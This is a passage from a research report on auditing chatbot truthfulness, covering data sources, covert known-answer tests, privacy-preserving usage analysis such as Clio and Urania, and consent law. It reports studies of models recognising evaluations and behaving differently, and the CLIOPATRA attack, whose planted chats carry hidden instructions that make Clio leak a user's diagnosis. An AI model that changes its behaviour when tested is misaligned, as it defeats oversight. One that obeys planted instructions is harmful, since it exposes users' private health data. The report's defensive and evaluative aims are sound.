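Questions on X are a poor guide to what people ask a chatbot in private, though. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 169,137 exchanges from spring 2025. Politics came up in 38.0% of them and health in 8.7%, and 76.8% of the users asked Grok only once. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers about 183,000 threads, and political and social disputes dominated the most frequent topics. Someone who tags Grok to win an argument about vaccines may phrase the question very differently from a parent who wants to know when a baby's next dose is due.

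Public posts can also become unavailable. By August 2026, 11.5% of the posts that users in Wack and Warren's study had questioned were gone or private. People may be more likely to delete a post after Grok labels it false, so an auditor should save posts and replies as they appear. Researchers may not be able to share those copies. Migliarini and colleagues released only post identifiers, which others can use to fetch the text from X unless the post has been deleted.

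### Donated chat histories

Donated histories come closest to ordinary private conversations. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT records under the right of access in European data-protection law and share them with the researchers. The participants first read about the risks and gave explicit consent. The researchers didn't collect the file with names and contact details, and they will delete the data within three years of finishing the project.

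The 138,231 conversations run from December 2022 to January 2026. They average 6.0 exchanges, compared with 1.7 in the larger release of WildChat. Health is the most common topic, at 10.1%. People had most of these conversations before they knew a researcher would read them, so they had no reason to change what they asked. The files also record which model wrote each answer. An auditor could therefore judge real answers from a known version that neither the model nor its developer could have tailored to the audit.

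So far researchers have mostly used donated conversations to study how people use chatbots, not whether the answers are true. Karnam and colleagues' collection, which averages about 370 health conversations a month, gives a rough idea of how much a truthfulness audit could learn from donations. With six answers per conversation and eight claims per answer, a month would yield nearly 18,000 claims. If these came evenly from all 300 users and the correlation between one user's claims were 0.1, they would provide only as much information as about 2,600 independent claims. That would usually be enough to certify that a chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% is below the 1% limit, but not one with a rate of 0.8%. Recruiting more donors would help much more than collecting longer histories.

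Donations can also cover people whom other sources miss. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A program on each participant's own computer removed names and contact details before the upload. But all participants did paid tasks online and two-thirds were men, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella don't treat them as representative of their countries.

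Most people who are asked to donate their chat histories don't. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) drew on a study in which 767 of 2,884 eligible ChatGPT users (27%) completed the study and donated their histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compared 237 people who donated their Character.AI chats with participants who didn't. Donors tended to confide more in chatbots and report lower well-being, and the researchers adjusted their results for such differences.

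The Character.AI users could also remove sensitive passages before submitting their chats. This option is fair, but like de-identification, it can remove details that an auditor needs.

Donors also agree to different terms. For *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026), a commercial data provider paid people who opted in to sharing their ChatGPT or Gemini histories, and the researchers received de-identified finance and health conversations. Under the consent form in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), donors could not have their histories deleted on request, because the researchers kept no link between a history and the person who donated it. Cutting that link protects donors from being identified, but it also prevents an auditor from asking them for missing details, such as the strength of those cold-and-flu sachets.

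### Choosing between them

| | WildChat replays | Grok's replies on X | Donated histories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freshness | New answers to prompts from 2023 and 2024 | Current, if the auditor collects them at once | Up to the month of donation |
| Representativeness | Short chats, mostly about writing | Public disputes, often political | Ordinary private use, but by paid volunteers |
| Consent | Users agreed to publication before chatting | Users posted in public, without separate consent to research | Users agreed to research afterwards |
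| Contamination | Anyone can train a model on the chats | Grok can read notes and other replies | Little risk for original answers, more for replays |

Contamination is the risk most likely to grow with time. Zhao and colleagues trained a model on part of WildChat to show that the collection was useful for training, and any developer can do the same. A model that has learned these conversations may recognise them, and then the replay is no longer covert. Sheahan and Carroll's 19 categories don't include awareness of being tested, so their results don't show whether this has happened. An auditor could give the model the first half of a long WildChat message and see whether it completes the rest word for word. Success would be a clear warning, though failure would not prove that the model had never seen the message.

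Donated conversations can have this problem too. They took place on the developer's service, so the developer already has them and may have trained later models on them if the users' settings allowed it. That training can't affect answers the chatbot has already given, but it can affect a replay. For a replay, the auditor should use conversations that are more recent than the new model's training data.

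Donated histories are the best of the three sources for the health certificate, because they contain the product's own answers to private questions. A certifier could recruit donors continuously and check their latest conversations without ever publishing the text. WildChat would still be useful for comparing developers, and Grok's replies for studying how a chatbot handles breaking news.

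## Known-answer questions sent through ordinary accounts

An auditor can also test a chatbot without using other people's conversations. Suppose a certifier opens an ordinary account and types "dads on lisinopril, can he have ibuprofen for a headache". A pharmacist has already written down what a correct answer must say, so the certifier can check the chatbot's reply against it. Retailers test their own staff in much the same way, by sending in "mystery shoppers" who pose as customers.

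This method tests the whole product, including its search tools and standing instructions, and can be done covertly. But the resulting error rate applies to the certifier's questions, which may not resemble what users ask.

### The Volkswagen precedent

Regulators used to measure cars' exhaust fumes only in a laboratory, where the car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen wrote engine software that recognised this test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software applied the full pollution controls during the test and weakened them on the road.

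In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University drove diesel cars on public roads with portable instruments attached. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, while a BMW mostly kept within it. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted using software to cheat on laboratory tests. Two years later, the EU began requiring new models to pass an on-road test as well as the laboratory one. It initially allowed 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, partly because portable instruments are less precise.

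The case shows that a product can pass a test it can detect and still fail badly in use, and that more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the problem. It also supports keeping both laboratory tests and tests in use, with a separate pass mark for each.

The comparison with Volkswagen fails in one important way. An instrument can measure a car's nitrogen oxides wherever it goes, but a known-answer question can test truthfulness only where experts have already settled the answer. Volkswagen's engineers also deliberately wrote software to recognise tests, whereas a model can learn to do so without anyone intending it, so there may be no incriminating code to find. Finally, Volkswagen could not watch the researchers drive, but a chatbot's developer receives every question an auditor sends.

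### News answers judged by journalists

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a large study of this type with the BBC, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They based the questions on what audiences search for and started a new chat for each one. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

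The journalists checked the answers for inaccuracy, poor sourcing, opinion presented as fact, added editorial comment and missing context. An inaccuracy was "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader, given the facts on the day of the answer.

They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had significant inaccuracies, including misquotation. The 45% figure is therefore not the share of answers that were false. This distinction matters most for Gemini, which had a significant problem in 76% of its answers and a sourcing problem in 72%.

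Nobody could have settled the answers to many of the questions in advance. Excluding sourcing problems, the journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, and in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" The rate was 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, where even a numerical answer was hard to settle because the information kept changing.

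The judges were also not neutral. Broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences, and the same report includes a call for regulators to act. Hiding the chatbots' names stops a journalist from favouring one of them but not from judging all four too harshly. Broadcasters rechecked every significant problem their journalists reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find errors the journalists missed.

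The study was also not designed to hide that it was a test. The recommended prompt began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible", which few ordinary users would type. Broadcasters that normally block chatbots from their websites lifted the blocks for the study.

In January 2026 a Polish readership research body presented a replication with similar results, according to Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (2026). The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the 2025 figures (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). The only published trend comes from the BBC, which found significant problems in 51% of answers in its first study and 37% in its second.

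### False premises and search summaries

A more recent test used questions whose correct answers were established in advance. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and put them to six chatbots and four search engines, as Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*. They asked, for example, why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NPR used NewsGuard's fact-checks to judge the AI answers, and failed any that repeated the false story or left its premise unchallenged.

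The chatbots debunked the false story in about three-quarters of cases, and all of them corrected the question about the monastery. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Bing's summaries failed to debunk most of the stories, but that result covers fewer than half of the 30 questions, because Bing produced no summary for the rest.

Automation allows much larger samples. At the request of *The New York Times*, the start-up Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches with questions from OpenAI's SimpleQA test and had GPT-5 compare Google's AI summaries with the known answers. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google upgraded the model, according to the *Times* article, which the *Miami Herald* reprinted as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* One summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum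 opened in 1986.

These figures cover only the answer to each question. A second model checked whether the cited pages supported everything else in the summary, and only 39% of the February summaries were both correct and fully supported. An unsupported claim can still be true, so the share of summaries without a false claim is probably between 39% and 91%.

Google objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Oumi replied that on a version Google has corrected, Gemini models score within about 3% of their SimpleQA results. This mostly answers the first objection, at least for a product with a 9% error rate. The health certificate would need a much more accurate answer key, because if 1% of the key were wrong, a perfect chatbot would appear to have a 1% error rate and fail. Oumi's reply doesn't address the objection that the questions are unrepresentative.

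### Making a question look ordinary

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether chatbots recognise disguised factual questions sent through consumer accounts. The nearest evidence, from small models and simulated scenarios, suggests that better wording helps disguise the questions but isn't enough.

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, had a model rewrite 200 prompts that small models had confidently labelled as tests, removing cues such as multiple-choice layouts and formal phrasing. After the rewrite, the models labelled 39% to 60% of the prompts as real use, depending on the model. The smallest models relied almost entirely on format, while the larger ones also recognised well-known benchmarks and reasoned about why someone would ask. Rewording would therefore probably do less to fool a leading chatbot, which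 may recognise the SimpleQA questions even when an auditor phrases them casually.

An auditor should write new questions that copy the way people currently type. Šekrst and Karlić (2026), in *How To Do Things With Prompts*, compared 1,000 ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. Users had become 14.9 percentage points less likely to spell out what they wanted done, and more likely to let the chatbot infer it. Researchers' own prose is a poor guide, because in *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), contexts written in the style of AI researchers raised the models' estimated probability of being in a test by 13% to 27%. Telling the models that they were talking to real users still left that probability at 15% to 55%.

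*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) used 20 questions to get models to sort test transcripts from real ones, and two of these would make a good checklist for an auditor. One is whether the person seems to already know what a good answer looks like, and the other is whether a subtly wrong answer would hurt anyone. A question about the year a museum opened looks like a test on both counts, unlike the question about the father's headache.

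Earlier turns make a question more natural. *LURE* (Ivanov and Africa, 2026) adds a test prompt to the end of a realistic record of an AI agent at work. It reports that the result is much harder to tell from real use than common benchmarks are, and can come close to real conversations. But turns borrowed from another model can leave traces. Li and colleagues found that the model that wrote a transcript affected how test-like it seemed, even after another model rewrote up to nine of its last messages. An auditor with an ordinary account avoids this problem because the chatbot writes all the earlier answers itself. A few messages about the father's cold would be enough lead-in.

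Making the test even more realistic can damage it. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the target model criticise each step of a simulated safety test and choose the most realistic version. They then showed the model a test and a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the test half the time.

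| Target model | Chose the ordinary test | Chose the refined test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

All four models still usually spotted the test, and the refined versions drifted from what the researchers had meant to examine. In a factual audit, such drift could change the correct answer. If a rewrite for realism adds that the father has taken ibuprofen for years, the pharmacist has to check the answer key again. However, the researchers' scenarios were long and designed to provoke misconduct, so they were surely harder to disguise than a question about a painkiller.

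Some recognition of test questions may also be harmless. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) scores a model's belief that a question came from a test separately from its belief that someone is testing it. A student who pastes in an exam question gives a chatbot good reason for the first belief but not the second. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) adds that if tests and real use contain the same tasks, any suspicion the tasks cause will occur in both, so the tests remain representative. An auditor could therefore base questions on donated chat histories, with the donors' consent, and include homework in proportion to its share of real use.

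### Staying hidden from the developer

A developer has more information for detecting an audit than the model does. A new account is easy to spot if it sends 30 unrelated questions in an hour, never replies to an answer and uses the same wording as 20 other accounts. Google's systems detected the standard browser-automation tool that Oumi tried first, so Oumi switched to one that hides the signs of automation. A developer that detected an audit could send the auditor's questions to a stronger model.

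The audit would be much harder to detect if auditors paid several hundred people to ask a few questions each, from their own accounts and at the times they would normally use the chatbot. But this brings personal data back into the audit, and a chatbot with memory of past conversations may tailor its answers to the user. If those conversations mention a stomach ulcer, its advice on ibuprofen should change, and the answer key should change to match.

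Developers can also fix how their systems handle the particular questions that an audit reveals. After NPR shared its failed queries with Microsoft, Bing stopped producing AI summaries for them, and Google said it had already updated some of its responses. Such fixes help people who ask the same questions, but repeating the test would overstate the improvement on other questions. A certifier should therefore use each question in only one audit and publish few examples.

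A developer could also close the auditor's accounts, because consumer terms of service commonly forbid automated extraction of answers and attempts to get round protective measures. A certifier's contract could give it permission to run the audit and bar the developer from trying to identify the accounts. The developer would then know that an audit was under way but not which questions belonged to it. Journalists who test a chatbot without such an agreement don't have this protection.

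Finally, these studies use few distinct questions. The EBU collected about 680 answers from each chatbot to only 30 questions. If 20% of a chatbot's answers were inaccurate and the answers were independent, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. If answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.1, it would be about 5.5 points. Repeating a question is still useful because Google's summaries can be right one moment and wrong seconds later, but new questions add more information. To certify an error rate below 1%, an auditor would need thousands of distinct questions. Writing and verifying 2,000 at half an hour each would take 1,000 hours.

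### Testing the graders

That work is easier to justify if the same questions also improve an audit of production traffic. The certifier can have the automated grader judge the chatbot's answers without seeing the answer key, then use the key to count the grader's mistakes.

Suppose the chatbot gets 60 of 2,000 known-answer questions wrong. The grader flags 48 of those 60 answers and 10 of the 1,940 correct ones, so its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity about 99.5%. If the grader flags 1.2% of comparable answers in real traffic, the corrected error rate is about 0.86%.

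That result depends heavily on the grader's specificity, which may be lower on real traffic because known-answer questions are easier to grade than most real ones. They have one settled answer, while real users leave out details such as the strength of the sachets. If specificity on real traffic were 99.0%, the corrected rate would be only 0.25%. The certifier should therefore estimate specificity from experts' checks of real conversations and use the known-answer questions mainly to estimate sensitivity. This set contains 60 errors, far more than experts would find in a random sample of the same size, but the 95% interval for sensitivity still runs from about 68% to 88%.

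The certifier should examine the 12 errors that the grader missed. If the grader accepted most of them because it makes the same factual mistakes as the chatbot, the certifier should try a grader from another developer. The certifier should also mix the known-answer items into ordinary batches, because the grader might also check more carefully if it detected a test.

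## Usage analysis that hides individual users, and attacks on it

A developer could also measure how often its chatbot misinforms real users and publish only the totals, so no outsider reads the conversations. Developers already publish usage statistics this way, mostly about what people use chatbots for.

### How Clio works

Anthropic built the best-documented tool of this kind, Clio, and now calls it Anthropic Insights. As Tamkin, McCain and colleagues explain in *Clio* (2024), it takes a sample of conversations through five steps:

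1. A language model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out private details.
2. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups similar answers into clusters.
3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and a short description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
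5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any cluster that still reveals something private.

Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each cluster. A description can count as private without naming anyone, for example if it points to a village of 100 people or a business with 15 staff. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on 19,476 synthetic chats with known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, Anthropic audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. But if the clusters averaged 50 conversations, there were only about 100 of them, and finding no leaks in 100 clusters is compatible with a leak rate of up to 3%.

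Clio also offers no formal privacy guarantee. Tamkin and colleagues write that such a guarantee is difficult to apply to Clio's rich descriptions, so they rely on several imperfect layers of protection and test the result.

### Differential privacy

The usual formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change what a developer publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take two sets of conversations, *x* and *x*′, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised analysis *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible outputs *E*,

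Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*x*′) ∈ *E*] + δ.

A smaller ε means stronger privacy. The δ is an allowance for rare failures, which developers set close to zero.

Suppose a developer publishes how many conversations last week were about a rare disease. A man suspects that his neighbour had one of them, and he knows that there were 40 others. If the developer publishes the exact count of 41, he learns that she did. Suppose the developer instead adds random noise with ε = 1. The noise is zero 46.2% of the time, and +1 or −1 17.0% of the time each, with larger values increasingly rare. The developer will then publish 41 with a probability of 46.2% if she asked about the disease and 17.0% if she didn't. The ratio of these probabilities is e, or about 2.7, which is the most that differential privacy allows at ε = 1. If the man thought there was a 50% chance that she had asked, seeing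 41 would raise it to 73%. With ε = 0.1 it would rise only to 52.5%, but the noise would typically be around 14, which is large relative to a count of 41.

Urania, developed by Google researchers, applies this to a system like Clio. It adds noise when it finds cluster centres and when it measures cluster sizes. For each sampled conversation, a model then picks up to five keywords from a fixed list, and Urania adds noise to the keyword counts. The model that writes the final description receives only the most frequent keywords, so it can't repeat a detail from a conversation.

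This protection reduces the number of topics the analysis finds. With privacy parameters that add up to 17, Urania covered 72% of the topics that an ordinary pipeline found. With parameters that add up to 5, it covered 8%, and the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even the stricter setting is not very strict, because its bound on how much one conversation can change the probability of a result includes a factor of e<sup>5</sup>, or about 148. The guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so someone who asks about the same illness every week gets less protection. If noise makes an empty cluster look large enough to publish, Urania describes it with random keywords, so it can report a topic nobody raised.

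Google has nevertheless used Urania in practice. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM image generation and editing?* (2026) applied it to study why people make and edit images with chatbots. Researchers are still improving on the method. *SHIP* (2026) points out that existing methods mostly count each attribute separately. An auditor with one noisy count of false answers and another of health questions couldn't tell how many of the false answers were about health.

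The noise should distort a truthfulness rate much less than a map of topics, because the rate needs one large total instead of thousands of small ones. Suppose a grader marks 1,600 of 200,000 claims false, and the auditor takes at most 50 claims from any user. To protect each user's entire contribution at ε = 1, the auditor has to add noise on a scale of 50 claims. This would change the total by less than 150 claims 95% of the time, or 0.075 percentage points on a rate of 0.8%. If experts check a smaller sample and find 40 false claims among 5,000, the same noise could be larger than that count, so the auditor should draw at most one claim from each user for that sample. The noise would then usually be no more than three claims.

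### Provably private insights

Differential privacy protects what the developer publishes, but someone at the company could still read the conversations. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin et al., 2025) describes Google's "provably private insights" system, which addresses this with trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a computer's hardware that even its operator can't look into.

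Slides published in 2026 by USENIX, a computing association, show how the system processes a recorded conversation. A language model inside the sealed area reads the transcript and gives it a label, such as "business meeting". The system limits how much each user can add to the counts, adds noise and withholds labels that are too rare. It uses an ε of 1 per user, not per conversation, when deciding which labels to reveal. The analyst can ask the model any question but gets back only noisy counts.

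Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* states that outsiders can inspect the server's processing, and Tandon (2026), in *Toward Provably Private Insights into AI Use*, describes the design as open source. Such inspection can show which program ran and that nobody read the transcripts, but not that the model chose the right labels.

### What totals can say about truth

An analyst could in principle also use Clio to count false answers, by having a model decide whether each conversation contained a false claim and then publishing the tally. Such a tally could easily mislead. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups put their own questions to the tool, each covering about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that a badly worded question can sort conversations into the wrong categories,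 and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on the public WildChat collection, where they could check the results, but some questions that worked there still produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if a question asks for a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one, and it may label a correct answer "overconfidence" because the answer didn't hedge. Anthropic measured Clio's accuracy only on topics, so the 94% accuracy figure doesn't apply to judgements of the model's behaviour. The appendix advises against using clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends classifiers with fixed categories instead. For a truthfulness audit, the categories should include "no false claim" and "cannot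 tell".

Anthropic's studies have used fixed categories to measure two faults related to untruthfulness. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied them to 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of these, or about one in 1,300, it found severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. In 0.048%, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief, such as acting on it. The second figure is probably too low, since many people never return to tell a chatbot what they did next.

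Sharma and colleagues validated the classifier against human ratings on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a loose test, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". An earlier screening step also dropped slightly more than 10% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs of any problem in the study.

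Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, in about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the conversations, and people checked a small subset of results on conversations that users had shared as feedback. The post gives no accuracy figure for the grader.

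Neither rate measures the share of claims that are false. Severe reality distortion mostly consisted of Claude endorsing what users already believed, often about other people's thoughts and feelings, which a fact-checker can't look up. The sycophancy study excluded requests for objective information, which the health certificate covers. But both studies detected a problem that users are unlikely to report. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe potential for distortion.

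### Extracting a diagnosis from a summary

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, showed how an outsider could make a system like Clio reveal what one person told a chatbot. They ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, with synthetic medical chats mixed into real ones from WildChat. (Kairouz also worked on Urania, a competing approach.)

The attacker wants to learn which of 47 diseases the target has, and already knows the target's age, gender and one symptom. If Clio drops clusters of fewer than 50 conversations, the attacker plants 49. Each mentions the known details, so that Clio will group it with the target's chat. Each also contains hidden instructions for the first model to copy the text unchanged and for the model that writes the description to include any medical history. If the target's chat joins the planted ones, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes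 its description, including the disease. Otherwise, Clio drops the cluster. The attacker can therefore use the minimum size, which is meant to hide individuals, to tell whether the attack worked.

Annamalai and colleagues tried this on 100 target chats, each among 1,000 others. In this version, the attacker names a disease only when a published description reveals one:

| Models running the copy of Clio | Chats for which the attacker named a disease | Share of those that were correct |
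|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 65% | 98.4% |
| Llama | 20% | 100% |
| Gemma | 19% | 100% |
| Claude | 17% | 100% |

The study's headline figure is 65%, but 17% is the fairer estimate for Anthropic's own system, because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The attack also succeeds less often as the sample grows. With Claude models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, it exposed 26% of the targets among 1,000 chats, 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Even 2% is a serious failure for the people exposed, because the attacker can be almost certain of their diagnosis.

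Clio's last layer of protection, an auditing model, did not stop this. It passed all 163 descriptions that revealed a disease and gave more than half of them the top privacy score, partly because they contained no names. The first layer leaked even without an attack. Claude Haiku 3, an old and small model, left the disease in 49% of its summaries and the age in 22%. These leaks may not matter much in a topic report that combines thousands of summaries, but a single summary is enough for a determined attacker.

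Anthropic considers planted conversations possible but impractical, because it publishes the dates of a study only afterwards and samples at random from a very large volume of traffic. Random sampling is a good defence against an attack on one person. If Clio read one conversation in 1,000, the attacker would have to plant about 49,000 to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would still be left out 99.9% of the time. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious users already send huge numbers of automated messages. A truthfulness audit would also be easier to attack than a general usage study if it sampled a large share of the conversations on a narrow topic, such as one month's questions about a rare disease.

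Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a group at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to identify users from the clusters in the 2026 pilot. The group identified nobody, but linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. This is consistent with the attack, because the group worked from finished clusters and couldn't plant anything beforehand.

Differential privacy protected users better. When Annamalai and colleagues attacked a version of Urania with ε = 25, only 15% to 51% of the attacker's answers were correct, depending on the model, because the noise often put an unrelated disease in the description. With ε = 50, 58% to 100% were correct. Both settings are far too weak for real use, and a stricter one should protect users better. A truthfulness audit can also avoid much of the danger by publishing counts of false claims instead of descriptions. These counts can't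 contain a diagnosis, although planted conversations could still distort them.

### Recognising people in the conversations themselves

Publishing whole conversations is riskier, because removing names leaves many other clues. Suppose a chat mentions a town of 20,000 people, a father aged 71 and his kidney transplant. About 100 men in the town might be 71, and probably at most one of them has had a kidney transplant. An acquaintance could identify him at once. A stranger would once have needed hours of searching, but a language model can now collect the clues from a long conversation and compare them with local news and social media. Anthropic's privacy rules for its pilot therefore assume an attacker with the most capable models available.

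Annamalai and colleagues note that WildChat, even after automated redaction, contained several sensitive chats that have since disappeared from the collection. Medical chats that remain include ages, symptoms and test results. Deleting a chat from the official collection does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

### When de-identification removes the facts

The obvious response is to remove more, including places, dates and ages. But an answer's truth often depends on exactly these details.

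Suppose that in March 2025 a woman asks a chatbot whether her husband Martin can have the shingles vaccine free on the NHS. She mentions that he was born on 3 June 1958 and that they live in Leeds. The chatbot says he can, because the NHS offers it from the age of 65. This is wrong because people in England who turned 65 before 1 September 2023 generally have to wait until they are 70, and Martin turned 65 that June.

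Suppose the developer removes the name, date of birth and city before anyone checks the answer. A careful grader would mark the claim "unsure", but a careless one would look up the vaccine, see that eligibility starts at 65 and mark it true. Blurring the details instead of deleting them doesn't help here. "Aged 66" leaves the question open, and so does "born in 1958", since a man born in October of that year would qualify.

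Another option is to replace each detail with a realistic substitute, used consistently throughout the conversation. For example, Martin becomes David, Leeds becomes Bradford and 3 June becomes 20 June. With these substitutes, the conversation still reads naturally and the chatbot's answer is still false. But if the software moves every date forward by 100 days, the birthday falls on 11 September and the false answer becomes true. If it replaces Leeds with Glasgow, Scottish rules apply. To choose safe substitutes, the software has to identify which details the answer depends on, and it can hardly do that without checking the answer first.

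That is a good reason to check before removing anything. An automated grader reads the original conversation and records its verdict, and the developer then strips identifying details from the text. This gives the most accurate verdicts, but the grader has to process identifiable health information. Its web searches must also leave out personal details, since a query containing Martin's date of birth and city would pass them to the search company. The grader could instead search for the general rule and compare the dates itself.

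However, an expert who later reviews the stripped conversation can't confirm the verdict. The grader could record the deciding fact in the broadest form that still settles the question, such as "lives in England, turned 65 before 1 September 2023, is not yet 70", which describes well over a million people. This would work less well for a patient whose answer depends on a rare combination of drugs.

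The third option is to run the grader inside a sealed environment like Google's and release only totals with noise added. Nobody at the developer would need to read about Martin, and an outsider might be able to confirm which grader had run. The grader would need a stored copy of the relevant medical pages, because live searches could leak details. Experts couldn't read the conversations either, so the auditor would have to measure the grader's accuracy on other conversations, such as those from users who agree to let experts read the originals.

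For the health certificate, checking before removal is the most practical choice today. The sealed environment would be an improvement once someone has shown that it works for fact-checking. Substitutes are better suited to examples that experts discuss or the certifier publishes, after someone has confirmed that each substitute leaves the verdict unchanged.

If a developer will release only stripped conversations, the certifier should at least measure how much the stripping hinders grading. It could grade the same few thousand claims before and after stripping, using conversations from users who consent, and count how many verdicts changed from true or false to "unsure".

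## Consent and data-protection law

A developer can ask each user for permission to run a test on a few thousand claims. For most other traffic, it relies on a privacy policy that users accepted when they opened their accounts, and on settings that many may never have looked at.

### What users are told

OpenAI tells European users, in OpenAI's *EU privacy policy*, that it de-identifies personal data and uses the result to study how people use its services, to improve them and to do research. It promises not to try to re-identify the data unless required to. A separate setting controls training, and Anthropic offers a similar choice:

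| | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The user's choice | Opt out of training on new conversations | Allow or refuse training |
| What the company may still train on after a refusal | A whole conversation, if the user rates an answer in it | Conversations flagged for safety review or reported by the user |
| Storage | Up to 30 days for temporary chats | Five years if the user allows training, otherwise 30 days |

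The ChatGPT entries come from OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* and *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. Anthropic's storage periods come from its *Updates to our consumer terms*. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks changes to such documents, quotes the exception for flagged conversations from the policy in force in May 2026. Anthropic has since revised that policy.

An audit that follows these permissions excludes people who opted out and everyone who uses temporary chats, which can bias the measured error rate. It also excludes business customers and software that calls the model through an API, because separate contracts cover their data. If a clinic's website runs a chatbot through the API, the audit misses its patients' questions, which may be more serious than most. The exceptions for conversations that someone has flagged or rated don't fill these gaps,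 because those conversations are hardly typical.

The training setting also doesn't reliably show what people think of an audit. A user may refuse to let a model learn from their messages but welcome a check of its answers. Another may have left training on because they never opened the settings, and be appalled to learn that a pharmacist had read their questions. OpenAI may have more legal room to audit conversations than it has used. According to ConductAtlas' summary, *OpenAI Privacy Policy*, the opt-out in the company's US policy of September 2026 applies to training but not to research. Williams and colleagues nevertheless replayed conversations only from users who allowed model improvement.

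A general policy can tell people about an audit, but accepting it is not informed consent under EU law, which requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and expressed by a clear action. Someone who accepts a long document that mentions "research" has not agreed to any particular study, and can't refuse that one use and keep the account. WildChat's users and the people who donated their chat histories gave something close to consent, because researchers asked them about a stated use and they could refuse.

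### When stripped text is still personal data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, doesn't always require consent, and it doesn't cover truly anonymous text. It covers information about a person if someone could identify that person using methods reasonably likely to be used. It can still cover a conversation without names if the text contains enough clues to someone's identity, or if the developer keeps a code that links the conversation to an account.

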